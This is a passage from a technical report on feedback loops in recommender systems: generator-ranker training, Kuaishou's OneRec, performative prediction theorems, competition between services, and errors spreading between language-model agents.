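Two-stage systems did considerably better than one-stage systems restricted to the generators' features. Interaction between components helped here because the ranker could use its extra features to improve on even the best generator. On the Amazon data, performance also improved as the number of generators grew, and the source of most of the regret shifted from the generators to the ranker.

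A short calculation explains the change. If a tenth of all items are optimal, the chance that ten generators choosing at random all miss is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one offers an optimal item about 65% of the time. That chance is 19% with two generators and 88% with 20. So a good ranker can make up for very bad generators if there are enough of them and good items are common. On a large platform, good items may be much rarer. If only one video in 10,000 were ideal for a given person, even 1,000 random candidates would include one less than 10% of the time.

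Hron and colleagues also prove two results about training. Proposition 1 concerns the ranker. Some learning algorithms guarantee a limit on their regret even if an adversary chooses the options in every round based on everything that has happened so far. A ranker that uses such an algorithm keeps this guarantee in a two-stage system, because the generators can't supply worse options than an adversary could. Engineers can therefore train such a ranker as if it worked alone.

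This guarantee covers only the choice among candidates. A ranker that receives ten poor candidates and shows the best of them has no regret. If the ranker is close to optimal, most of the remaining loss comes from the generators. The ranker still affects that loss because it determines which reactions the generators learn from.

### Why more data may not help a generator

Two common ways to train generators are to train every generator on all the items shown to users ("training-on-all") and to train each one only on items from its own pool ("training-on-own"). In Proposition 2, Hron and colleagues construct a case for each method in which total regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, as it also does when items are recommended at random.

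In the case where training-on-all fails, Generator 1 can propose only item A, and Generator 2 can propose B or C. Generator 2 has access to only two features of each item:

| Item | True average reward | Features available to Generator 2 | Prediction after training-on-all | Prediction after training-on-own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pool 1) | 0.25 | (0, −1) | −0.375 | not needed |
| B (pool 2) | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
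| C (pool 2) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 0.375 | 1.00 |

Generator 2 has one weight for each feature. The second feature is −1 for A and 1 for C, so a weight of w on that feature predicts −w for A and w for C. The data on A fit best with w = −0.25, and the data on C fit best with w = 1. The best compromise is halfway, at 0.375. The generator then ranks B above C and proposes B every time. The ranker can choose only between A and B, so each recommendation earns 0.5 instead of 1. Picking one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average.

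More data would only tighten the generator's estimate around 0.375. The ranker uses a feature that separates A from C, but the generator doesn't have it. Training-on-own solves the problem here because w goes to 1 without the data on A, and the generator then proposes C.

In the opposite case, items 1 to 4 are worth 0.75, 1, 0.17 and 0.875, and Generator 2 handles items 2 to 4. In its features, items 1 and 2 look identical, and item 4 is their mirror image. Under training-on-own, the high values of items 2 and 4 nearly cancel out, so the generator proposes item 3, the worst. Adding data on item 1, which Generator 2 can never propose, makes it favour item 2, the best.

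Hron and colleagues chose these pools to cause problems, so the proposition shows that such problems can happen but not how often. The proof also covers only linear models. But it does show that no simple rule can determine which data to give a generator, because the right choice depends on what the other generators handle.

### Training the generators together

Platforms can usually decide which items each generator handles, and Hron and colleagues propose learning this division with a mixture of experts. Another small model, the gate, gives each generator a weight for each combination of user and item. Training adjusts the gate and all the generators together. A generator learns mostly from the cases where it has a high weight and already predicts well, so it gradually specializes. In the three-item example, the gate could assign A to Generator 1, so that A no longer distorts Generator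 2's prediction for C.

They tested this on the Amazon data with 100 items, comparing it with similar generators whose pools were fixed at random. They measured precision at 5 (the share of the top five recommendations that are correct) and recall at 5 (the share of all correct items that appear in the top five). The mixture of experts improved both in most settings, but not with the smallest training set, which had 100 examples per item. The paper shows the gains in graphs and gives no overall number.

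The experiment compared joint training with random pools, which a competent team could probably beat with pools designed by hand. It also used a fixed dataset, so the ranker's choices didn't affect what the generators learned later. The result is evidence that joint training divides the work better, but it doesn't show that joint training would have kept the clock video in circulation.

### From worse recommendations to harm

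Hron and colleagues had no access to a live platform and measured only the quality of recommendations. Concluding from their results that users are harmed takes a further inference, because regret depends on what the platform counts as a reward. If the reward is a click, a generator that fails to find videos promoting extreme diets has high regret for the users who would click on them, even though those users are better off not seeing them.

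Losing the clock video would hurt someone only if they couldn't easily find it elsewhere and its replacement was worse for them by some standard other than clicks. Such losses would have a lasting effect on what people see only if they kept affecting the same topics or people, because random misses by the generators would hardly narrow anyone's feed. The losses would also have to persist despite the random exploration, new uploads and hand-written rules that platforms use to keep feeds varied. These experiments don't test any of those conditions.

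### Search, feed and notifications in one log

The same mechanism can connect search, the home feed, related items and notifications when their models learn from one interaction log.

Suppose someone searches a shopping app for a cot to give to a friend and clicks on one. The home feed's generator then supplies baby products based on that click. The ranker shows ten, and the person clicks on two out of curiosity. The notification model now has three clicks to learn from, so it sends an offer on prams, which the person also clicks on. The log contains four clicks on baby products, but three of them are responses to the platform's recommendations. A model that treats all four as independent signs of interest will overestimate how much this person wants baby products.

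Each team's predictions would look correct in its own records. Labelling every click with the part of the app where it happened would help, but the two clicks in the home feed would be labelled "home feed", with nothing to connect them to the search.

Zalando's data show how such a connection enters training. Each example paired a click in the similar-items row with the last 12 products the customer had viewed. Anything that led the customer to those products, including search results or other recommendations, could therefore affect what the ranker learned. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues also found that, on these data, a simple method based on which items go together included the customer's next click in its top 20 predictions 81% of the time, compared with 72% and 70% for two advanced models. They suggested that bias from the live system's feedback loop might be one reason, but customer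 behaviour could also explain the result, and they didn't investigate further.

A shared log can also correct a feedback loop. If a few people search for "antique clock repair" and click on the forgotten video, the log records those clicks even though the feed's generator didn't suggest the video. The generator can then learn from them if its engineers include search data in its training.

### Does merging the stages remove the loop?

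One possible remedy for the problems caused by separate stages is to combine them, as some recent systems partly do. In *Gryphon-v2* (2026), for example, the generator and the ranking module share the network that processes a user's history, and the ranking module learns from a larger training process that includes a separate "teacher" ranker.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, went further with OneRec, a system designed to replace the whole sequence of stages (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *OneRec*, 2025). It gives each video a short code, and similar videos share the first few numbers. A single model generates the codes of the videos to recommend, much as a language model generates words. In a live test, OneRec increased watch time by 1.6%.

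Deng and colleagues argue that in the older design, each stage limits how well the next can perform. A single model has no separate stages, so an early stage can't drop an item before a later one scores it. But the model still learns from users' reactions to what they were shown. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the model's initial training data were videos chosen by the old system, which kept it from improving on that system's selection.

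To get past this limit, they let OneRec generate new recommendations and trained it on scores from a separate reward model, which predicts how users would respond. This provides a signal about videos that users haven't seen. However, the reward model was trained on users' recorded reactions, so its score for a clock video that hardly anyone has seen is extrapolated from other videos.

The reward model also ended up acting as a ranker. When OneRec's own top choices went straight to users of the main Kuaishou app, time spent in the app changed by only 0.01% compared with the old system. When OneRec generated many candidates and the reward model selected from them, time spent rose by 0.54%. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that the generative model in this second version is a retrieval stage again.

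Tests of Kuaishou's next version, OneRec-V2, provide unusually direct evidence that a model's performance depends on which system selected its training data. By then the original OneRec was handling 25% of traffic and the old system most of the rest, and both contributed to the log. The engineers trained one model only on reactions to the old system's choices, and another on a mixture of about the same size that included reactions to OneRec's choices. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the first model reduced video views by 0.9% and comments by 5.0% on the main app, compared with the original OneRec. The second increased them by 0.7% and 6.4%. These results come from live A/B tests, which have problems of their own when groups share data, as discussed later. They also measure the effect of a single change in the data and don't show what a feedback loop would do over months.

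The engineers also tested the new version against the original OneRec by using the new version for every request from 1% of users. On the main app, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29%, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no history, fell by 44.7%. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, those views fell by 36.7%. The original OneRec had reportedly improved the position of such videos, so merging the stages can't be the whole explanation for the drop. But the test shows that a merged model can raise engagement while sharply reducing the exposure of items that most need new data.

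Chen and colleagues found a mechanism that could make this kind of loss worse. They studied reinforcement learning, which engineers now commonly use to improve generative recommenders after initial training. The model generates 16 candidates for each user. If the user's actual next choice is among them, training rewards that item and penalizes the other 15. But the log records only one next choice, and the other 15 may also have been good recommendations. Many are items that similar users chose. Because one network serves all users, penalizing an item for one user also lowers its score for similar users.

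On a dataset of Amazon office products, the share of users whose next item was in the model's top 10 rose from 16.0% to 16.4% after this training, but the share whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The top-500 share also fell on the other four datasets, by 0.04 to 1.5 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalties, the drop disappeared, but so did the improvement at the top of the list.

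Their remedy keeps the penalties and adds a term to the training objective that preserves the original order of some items outside the 16. This brought the top-500 figure for office products back to 52.1% and kept the improvement at the top. They trained each model on a fixed log without a ranker, so they didn't measure the effects over repeated rounds. If a platform used such a model to supply candidates, the items it dropped would get no reactions and would be missing from the next log.

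Merging the stages therefore turns a hidden loop between two models into a direct loop through one. This helps because one team has all the records and can change the whole objective at once. *OneRec Technical Report*, for example, describes how Kuaishou's model showed more low-quality viral videos when its output wasn't filtered. Engineers lowered the reward for such videos when they became too common, which cut the videos' exposure by 9.6% without reducing watch time. But a merged model produces no separate list of candidates, so engineers can't check at which stage the clock video disappeared. They also can't hold the generator fixed while the ranker learns, which the four-run test requires.

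Platforms also keep adding components around the merged model. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a second Kuaishou model that both retrieves items and supplies information to OneRec, and it worked best when used in both ways. The system that *SWIM* (2026) tested on Kuaishou's main feed still had separate modules for retrieval, ranking and generating lists. The generator turned 60 candidates into about 70 possible lists, and another learned model chose the one the user saw.

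## Can learners that are stable alone become unstable together?

In theory they can, and a little arithmetic shows how. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let s(t) be the number of cycling videos a person watches on day t. Left alone, this person would watch one a day. A recommender learns from each day's viewing and promotes cycling the next day in proportion, which adds 0.6 videos for every one watched the day before:

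s(t+1) = 1 + 0.6 s(t)

Viewing starts at zero, rises to 1, 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and eventually settles at 2.5, because each increase is 60% as large as the one before.

Now suppose that a second recommender, with the same influence, learns from the same viewing. The two effects add up:

s(t+1) = 1 + 1.2 s(t)

Viewing goes 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grows without limit, because each increase is 20% larger than the one before.

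This growth is emergent in the sense defined earlier. Suppose both recommenders start by promoting cycling as if the person watched one video a day. If neither learns, viewing stays at 2.2 videos a day. If one learns while the other stays fixed, viewing settles at 4. Viewing keeps growing only when both learn.

Real signals can't grow forever, because people run out of time. If this person can't watch more than ten videos a day, viewing climbs through 7.44 and 9.93 and then stays at ten, where both models would predict it perfectly. On a real service, instability might therefore look like a person stuck at an extreme level of viewing, here four times what one recommender would have produced.

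If promotion instead puts people off, one recommender gives s(t+1) = 1 − 0.6 s(t). Viewing goes 1, 0.4, 0.76, 0.54, swinging less each time as it approaches 0.63. Two recommenders give s(t+1) = 1 − 1.2 s(t), and the swings grow, with viewing going 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49. Nobody can watch a negative number of videos, so the person would watch one cycling video every other day and none in between.

### Models that change what they predict

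Both versions are cases of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is trying to predict. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, trace the formal framework to a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. It represents a model by its parameters θ and people's response by D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining then means choosing the next model to fit the data that the last one produced:

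θ_{t+1} = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. In the cycling example with one recommender, a model that predicts 2.5 is stable because it leads the person to watch 2.5 videos.

A stable state is not necessarily a good one, as the person stuck at ten videos a day shows. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we count its own effect on the data, and Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest such loss. Even an optimal model minimises only prediction error.

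Some systems have no stable model. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the 2020 paper that can be applied to a notification service. Suppose the service reminds anyone whose predicted chance of returning is 50% or less, and people return if and only if they get a reminder. A model that predicts 0 triggers reminders, so everybody returns. The retrained model then predicts 1, so no reminders go out and nobody returns. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, even with only one learner.

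### A condition for several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to several learners. In one example, multiple navigation apps forecast travel times. Drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, which changes the traffic that every app then learns from.

In their model, learner i chooses parameters x_i, but its data come from a distribution D_i(x₁, …, x_n) that depends on every deployed model. In each round, all the learners retrain on the data that the last set of models produced. A combination of models is stable if no learner could do better on the data that this combination produces. Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such combination, and that repeated retraining converges to it, if

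ρ = √( Σ (β_i γ_i / α)² ) < 1

γ_i is learner i's exposure to feedback. It limits how far the learner's data can move for each unit of change in all the models taken together, so it includes both the learner's own influence and its rivals'. The earth mover's distance measures this movement. It is roughly the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one set of data into the other.

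The other two quantities describe training. β_i measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the gradient, which training uses to correct the model. α measures how sharply the loss rises as the models move away from their best values. The larger α is, the less a shift in the data moves the best model. The theorem requires α > 0, which rules out losses with flat stretches or several separate low points.

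After each round, the distance from the stable combination is at most ρ times what it was before. In the cycling example, if the loss is half the squared error, α and β are both 1. When both predictions rise by 1, the combined change has length √2 and the data move by 1.2. Each γ is therefore 1.2/√2, or about 0.85, and ρ = √(0.85² + 0.85²) = 1.2, which equals the growth factor. With one recommender, ρ is 0.6.

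With n equally influential recommenders of this kind, ρ is n times the influence of each one. Nine recommenders with an influence of 0.1 each would meet the condition, but ten would not. A model that passed every test at launch could therefore become part of an unstable system because other companies launched similar ones.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose service A's data depend on service B's model with a strength of 1.2, but B's data depend on neither model. Then ρ is 1.2, yet retraining settles after two rounds because A's model never affects the data A is later trained on. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) records such differences with a coefficient a_ij for each pair, which measures how much learner j's deployment disturbs learner i's gradient. Here the coefficient for A's effect on B is zero, so there is no loop between them.

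All of this assumes that learners take the latest data as given and ignore their own influence on them. A learner that accounted for its influence would aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner can lower its loss by changing its model, even after counting the effect on its data. Narang and colleagues show that Nash equilibria are harder to find and usually differ from the equilibria of learners that ignore their influence. A learner that accounts for its influence isn't necessarily better for users, because it has the incentive described earlier to make people more predictable as well as to predict them.

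### Learning rates and chaos

The swinging version of the cycling example can do worse than swing. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that similar systems can become chaotic. They study n learners that all predict the same outcome y from a list of features x. Their motivating case is a group of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. The outcome follows

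y = ⟨θ⁰ − Σ λ_i θ^i, x⟩ + x₀

The angle brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. θ⁰ contains the weights that would apply if nobody made predictions, θ^i contains learner i's weights, and x₀ is noise. λ_i is learner i's individual influence, and the λ_i add up to the collective influence L. Because of the minus sign, higher predictions lower the actual outcome. For example, if every learner raises its weight on a feature by 0.1 and L is 14, the feature's real weight falls by 1.4.

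Each learner's weights are positive and add up to 1. After each round, the learner multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how much raising that weight would have reduced its error, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets how large these adjustments are.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given group of learners, the models converge to the stable point if the learning rates are all small enough and not too different from one another, and if the equilibria meet some technical conditions. In this setting, the stable point is also optimal.

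The second theorem instead holds the learning rate fixed. It shows that, with two features, there is always a level of collective influence above which the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. A small error in measuring the starting point can therefore ruin a long-range forecast, even though the equations contain no randomness.

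In a simulation, Piliouras and Yu set the learners' influence, L, to 14 and the learning rate, η, to 0.05. The stable point puts 70% of the weight on the first feature. Starting from 20%, their formula gives weights of 100%, 84%, 39%, 98% and 47%, and the weight never settles. With the same influence and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes from 20% to 53%, 65%, 68% and 69%, approaching the stable point. Adding noise to the learners' data didn't change either result.

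By the same formula, at a learning rate of 0.05, the stable point stops attracting nearby models once collective influence passes about 8.5. Eight learners with an influence of 1 each could settle there. If a ninth joined, they would start to oscillate, though full chaos requires more influence.

However, this result depends on the learners' total influence, not on how many there are. One learner with an influence of 14 is as chaotic as 14 learners with an influence of 1 each, and Piliouras and Yu point out that their theorem covers the single-learner case. Merging several models into one, as Kuaishou did with the stages of its recommender, would therefore not help if the merged model had the same total influence and learning rate. Adding learners is a problem because it usually adds influence, and because no one can work out the total from a single learner's records.

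### What slower learning can fix

Slower learning can fix only one of the two kinds of instability. Suppose both recommenders in the cycling example move their predictions halfway towards each new observation. If promotion puts people off, the predictions go 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and settle. If promotion attracts people, the half-steps cut growth from 20% a round to 10%. Smaller steps slow the growth further but never stop it, because each new observation is still higher than the prediction.

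The theorem that small learning rates are enough applies to the first kind of loop, because Piliouras and Yu's equation has a minus sign. Many of the loops described in earlier sections are of the second kind, in which exposure increases the behaviour that leads to more exposure. For those, the platform has to reduce the influence itself, for instance by limiting how much predicted interest can raise a topic's share of the feed.

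Another approach is to retrain on all the data collected so far instead of just the latest batch. For suitable losses, this is a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning that its average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo study such algorithms. In the notification example, the predictions become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 instead of 0, 1, 0, 1, and they approach 0.5.

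They prove that if every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, the collection of all the models deployed so far becomes stable, meaning that on average over that history, no learner could have done better with some other fixed model. The proof holds for any number of learners and any strength of influence on people, so it covers cases where ρ is greater than 1. It also extends to data that depend on the entire history of recommendations, as a listener's taste in music might.

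The stable result is a mixture of past models, and the latest model may still be unstable. Other researchers showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model when ρ is greater than 1 is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which computer scientists generally believe can't be done efficiently. To use the stable mixture, a platform would pick one of its old models at random. With several platforms, the guarantee applies to combinations of models that were live at the same time, so the platforms would all have to go back to the same randomly chosen date, which rivals are unlikely to arrange.

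Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true of loops in which a model keeps changing because it no longer fits its data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to people. In the notification example, the predictions approach 0.5, but each small movement across the threshold still switches the reminders on or off, so everybody keeps returning one day and staying away the next. If viewing can't exceed ten videos a day, learners that use all past data still end up at ten, but take much longer to get there.

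### When users choose between services

In the settings described so far, people respond to every model at once. They can also leave one service for another, which changes each service's data even if nobody's tastes change. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study a population of several groups. Each group gradually moves towards the services that make smaller errors for it, and each service retrains to reduce its average error on its current users.

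In an invented example adapted from one of theirs, group A wants no news stories on its home page, group B wants one and group C wants five. A and B each make up 45% of users and C makes up 10%. A service has to show the same number to everybody, and a user's loss is the square of the difference between the number shown and the number wanted.

| Arrangement | First service | Second service | Average loss |
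|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 0.95 stories for everyone | none | 2.05 |
| Two services, poor split | 0 stories for A | 1.73 stories for B and C | 1.31 |
| Two services, best split | 0.5 stories for A and B | 5 stories for C | 0.23 |

Both splits are stable. In the poor split, group B would be worse off with the first service (a loss of 1 instead of 0.53), and neither service could improve its average by changing its number. Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses only one service in every stable outcome.

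They also prove that the total loss, which is the same whether summed by group or by service, never rises. When a group moves to a better service, its part of the total falls and the rest stays the same. When a service retrains, the loss of its current users falls. This rules out the kind of endless growth that the two cycling recommenders produced.

More services usually make things better for users as a whole. Even the poor split in the example is better than a single service. Dean and colleagues show that if one service splits into two identical halves while some of its users are imperfectly served, the slightest difference between the halves will lead to a lower total loss. In earlier research on single learners, poorly served minorities left, so the model received less data about them and served the group even worse. But if there is a second service, the people who leave can join it,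 and their data can train its model.

The gains are uneven, though. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept adding services, the total loss fell but some groups ended up worse off. Services that each follow their own interest can also get stuck in a bad split, as in the table, and finding the best split is as hard as a well-known clustering problem. Even the best split can leave a very small group with an extremely high loss. Dean and colleagues say that whether it is desirable for each group to have its own service depends on the application.

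### A less favourable verdict

Three of the same researchers later reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about similar dynamics. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes an "overspecialization trap", in which a service improves its model for its existing users and so becomes less attractive to everyone else. It then gets no data about those other people and can't learn to serve them.

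Narang and colleagues study a market in which each user has a favourite service, for reasons such as habit or brand loyalty. With probability τ, the user goes to the favourite regardless of quality. Otherwise, the user picks the service with the smallest error. The chosen service updates its model after each visit. They prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets where a single model could serve the whole population almost perfectly, but training leads some service to a model with arbitrarily large average error across the population.

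The main difference from the 2022 result is which users count. Dean and colleagues add up each person's loss at the service that person uses. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* measures each model's loss over the whole population, including people who never use it. The best split in the table is optimal by the first measure but very poor by the second. The service with five news stories has a loss of zero for its own users, but its average loss would be 18.45 if the whole population had to use it.

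At the equilibrium in the 2026 theorem, each service's model is the best possible one for the users it receives, so on average it suits them at least as well as the good general model would. The harm falls on people who later need a different service, perhaps because their own has closed or their friends have moved. The new service's model has learned from people unlike them.

The right measure therefore depends on how easily people can switch services and how long they stay. How badly the other services would treat them matters little if they can always switch at once to the one that suits them best, but it matters a lot if habit or a lack of alternatives keeps them somewhere unsuitable. The first measure is suited to assessing average satisfaction today, while a regulator concerned that a market is about to lose a competitor would want the second.

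The proof also covers only markets in which habit dominates. When quality matters more, a market may have several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the services reach. Narang and colleagues studied that case through experiments, setting τ to 0.3 and using film ratings from 69,474 people, census records from 38,221 people and a set of Amazon reviews. On all three datasets, some services ended up with models that did much worse on the full population than a model trained on everyone's data.

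### Asking a rival's model

The proposed remedy is for a service to probe its rivals before it starts learning from its own users. It samples people from the whole population, queries other services' models for predictions about them, and uses the median prediction as a substitute for the truth. It then trains on a mixture of these median predictions and its own users' reactions, with a parameter p setting the weight on the predictions.

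Learning from rivals' answers works only if the answers are good. If more than half of the rivals have good general models, the service can use the median of all rivals' answers. If only one does, the service has to know which one. If every rival has overspecialized, the service can still learn by sending each question about a person to that person's favourite service, which has data on similar people, but it needs to know which service each person prefers.

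Narang and colleagues tested this last version with one service probing and the others learning as usual, with τ set to 0.7. On the census data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job, the probing service's accuracy on the full population rose from about 60% to 78%, about one percentage point below that of a model trained on everyone. On the film ratings, its mean squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. In a separate test on the census data, 50 questions were enough for most of the gain. Probing still helped when some of the questions went to the wrong rival.

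A service that weights the answers heavily may become slightly worse for its existing users, so it might not do this without outside pressure. Recommenders are also harder to probe than these models. Narang and colleagues suggest opening an account on a competitor's service, but the feed shows only which films the competitor selected, not how it would have rated the rest.

Probing also creates a new connection between learners. In these experiments, the service probed the models once, after they had stopped changing. If several services kept probing one another while learning, each would train on outputs partly shaped by its own earlier ones. Narang and colleagues warn that this could cause instability similar to model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train repeatedly on the output of other models.

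### The distance from real recommenders

These theorems prove that instability and overspecialization are possible, but the learners in them are much simpler than those on real platforms. Most of the proofs assume a loss with a single lowest point, which is reasonable for a linear model but not for a neural network like X's ranker. Narang and colleagues repeated the census experiment with small neural networks and saw the same pattern. This suggests the pattern may extend to more complex models, but the experiment was much simpler than a ranker with a catalogue of millions of items.

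A more basic difference is that the learners in performative prediction observe the outcomes they predict, whereas a recommender gets no reactions to items it didn't show, such as the clock-repair video. None of these models combines that kind of missing data with several learners that influence the same people's tastes.

User behaviour is also largely assumed. In the film and census experiments, an algorithm assigned people's favourite services by grouping similar users, so the experiments contain no real choices between platforms. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, reviewed mathematical models of how recommenders and users affect each other. They found that researchers had mostly used these models to anticipate harm or design remedies, and had paid little attention to measuring the interactions on real services. They partly blame a disconnect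 between the people who develop the models and the people who build recommenders and simulators.

The theorems depend most on how far each service's data move when either model changes, and those measurements are missing. Without them, nobody can tell whether ρ is above or below 1 for a pair of real services. A company that owns both models could change one at a time and record what happens to the other's data. Two rival companies would have to share their logs or coordinate their releases to do the same.

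## What changes when the components are language-model agents?

The learned components described so far mostly affect one another through people's reactions. Language-model agents can also affect one another directly, by exchanging messages before any person sees a recommendation. Many keep notes between sessions, so their behaviour can change without retraining.

The number of papers on recommenders with language-model agents rose from about 30 in 2024 to about 90 in 2025, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026). There is much less evidence about how these agents behave in feedback loops, and most of it comes from simulations.

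### Agents, environment and protocol

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, which they revised in 2026, define a multi-agent system as a triple:

MAS = (A, E, Π)

A is the set of agents. E is the environment they share, which for a recommender includes the catalogue, users' histories, the current candidates and people's feedback. Π is the communication protocol. It consists of a matrix C, in which C_ij = 1 if agent i may send messages to agent j, and a list of the permitted message types.

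The smallest example has two agents. A recommendation agent sends a ranked list of products to an evaluation agent, which replies with a report on any that break the store's policies.

In a larger example, nine agents help a parent plan a Mickey Mouse birthday party. A chat agent asks about colours and diets, and the parent answers "gluten free". A second agent looks up earlier sessions, and a third checks whether they are relevant. A fourth starts three specialists, which search the catalogue for cakes, decorations and party favours. Another agent checks that the results match the theme and the diet, and the last one ranks them. If the parent then asks for a bigger cake and balloons, parts of the process run again. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo offer this pipeline as an illustration and report no results for it.

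Their definition is broad, since an agent can be a language model, a conventional ranker or a set of rules. X's candidate generators and ranker would nearly fit it, with candidate lists as the messages. Lin and colleagues instead require at least one language-model agent that can plan and act using tools and memory. They place multi-agent systems at level 5 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 6.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo define agentic systems broadly, so they separate structure from control. A party planner that always searches for cakes, then decorations, then favours has the structure of an agentic system, but its engineers chose the order in advance. A fully agentic planner chooses its own next step, such as asking about allergies before it searches. Feedback loops are easier to find when the order is fixed, because engineers can list every path an error could take. If agents open and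 close channels themselves, as the definition allows, those paths can differ from one request to the next.

### How an error spreads between agents

Suppose the cake specialist misreads a product description and reports that a cake is gluten free. The checking agent reads "gluten free" and approves the cake, and the ranking agent puts it first. The chat agent then tells the parent that the cake is safe for the guests, so all four agents' messages agree because of the specialist's one mistake.

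Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo trace such cascades to shared context. Each message joins a common record that later agents read, and language models typically treat a confident false statement in that record as fact. They give a formula for the probability that at least one message to the user is wrong:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

Here p_i is the probability that agent i's message is wrong after any checks. With five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, P is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With nine such agents, as in the party planner, it is 37%.

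Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely. Agents built on the same language model tend to share its weaknesses, and an agent that reads a false statement may repeat it. With these error rates, the share of requests containing an error can range from 5%, if all five agents fail on the same requests, to 25%, if no two ever do. The formula's 23% is therefore close to the worst case.

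Shared mistakes affect fewer requests than independent ones, but they are harder to catch because the agents agree when they are wrong. Suppose three agents vote on whether a cake is gluten free, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.7% of requests. If they share all their errors, the majority is wrong on 5%, the same as a single agent.

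The formula also assumes that every error reaches the user. A simple model of a chain of agents shows how much depends on this. Suppose each agent turns a correct message into a wrong one with probability p, and repairs a wrong message with probability c. If q_n is the probability that the message is wrong after n agents, then

q_{n+1} = (1 − c) q_n + p (1 − q_n)

If each agent has a 5% chance (p) of introducing an error and none repairs errors, the chance of an error after five agents is again 23%. If each agent also repairs half of the errors it receives (c = 0.5), that chance falls to 8.9%, and even in an endless chain it would not exceed p/(p + c), or 9.1%. The danger of long chains therefore depends heavily on how often agents repair errors.

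Some evidence on this comes from outside recommendation. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of language models on questions from ten fields. Each model received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score how poorly the claims were supported. In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, which suggests that later models removed more unsupported material than they added. The score isn't an error probability, so it can't replace p in the formula.

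Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same chains, so some correct content was apparently lost as well. In a recommender, omissions can matter as much as false claims. If a summary of the parent's request leaves out the gluten restriction, it contains nothing false, but a cake chosen from it could still make a guest ill.

### Mistakes that outlast the conversation

Many language-model agents condense each exchange into a short note, merge it with earlier notes and retrieve the relevant ones later. A mistake about a shopper can therefore outlast the session, whereas an agent without lasting memory would lose it when the session ended. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo use the term "memory drift" for a wrong or outdated note that keeps affecting recommendations until somebody corrects it.

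Suppose the party planner records "gluten free" as the parent's lasting preference, although it applied only to two guests. When the parent plans a dinner the next month, the assistant suggests only gluten-free pasta. The parent buys some because it is offered, and the assistant counts the purchase as further support for its note. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe a memory format that counts how often a note has been updated, and they suggest using this count to decide whether a preference is reliable. Here, the mistake would raise the count. The feedback loop is hidden because the store's log shows only that the customer keeps buying gluten-free food.

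The repair rate matters here too. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of creating a wrong note about the user. If these notes are never removed, about 40% of users have at least one after 50 sessions. If each later session has a 10% chance of removing the error, the share levels off at about 9%. Letting people see and edit what an assistant has stored about them could therefore make wrong notes much less common.

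These numbers are invented. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo propose measures of memory drift, such as the share of retrieved notes that are no longer true, but they don't report how often drift happens.

### Do extra agents improve recommendations?

Additional agents might still be worthwhile if they improve the recommendations enough. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested this with Amazon purchase histories. Each pipeline received a user's history and ranked ten products, one of which was the user's real next purchase. Every agent used GPT-5 mini. They ran the test on 400 randomly chosen users and on another sample of 400 users with unusually varied histories.

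Ranking quality was measured with NDCG@10, which in this test gives 1 point if the real purchase comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and so on. A random order averages 0.454.

| Pipeline | NDCG@10, random users | NDCG@10, varied histories | Cost, random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 0.7197 | 0.6316 | 1× |
| Ranker and critic | 0.6922 | 0.6247 | 3.8× |
| Two agents debating | 0.7209 | 0.6349 | 4.3× |
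| Planner, three rankers and an arbitrator | 0.7159 | 0.6471 | 5.2× |

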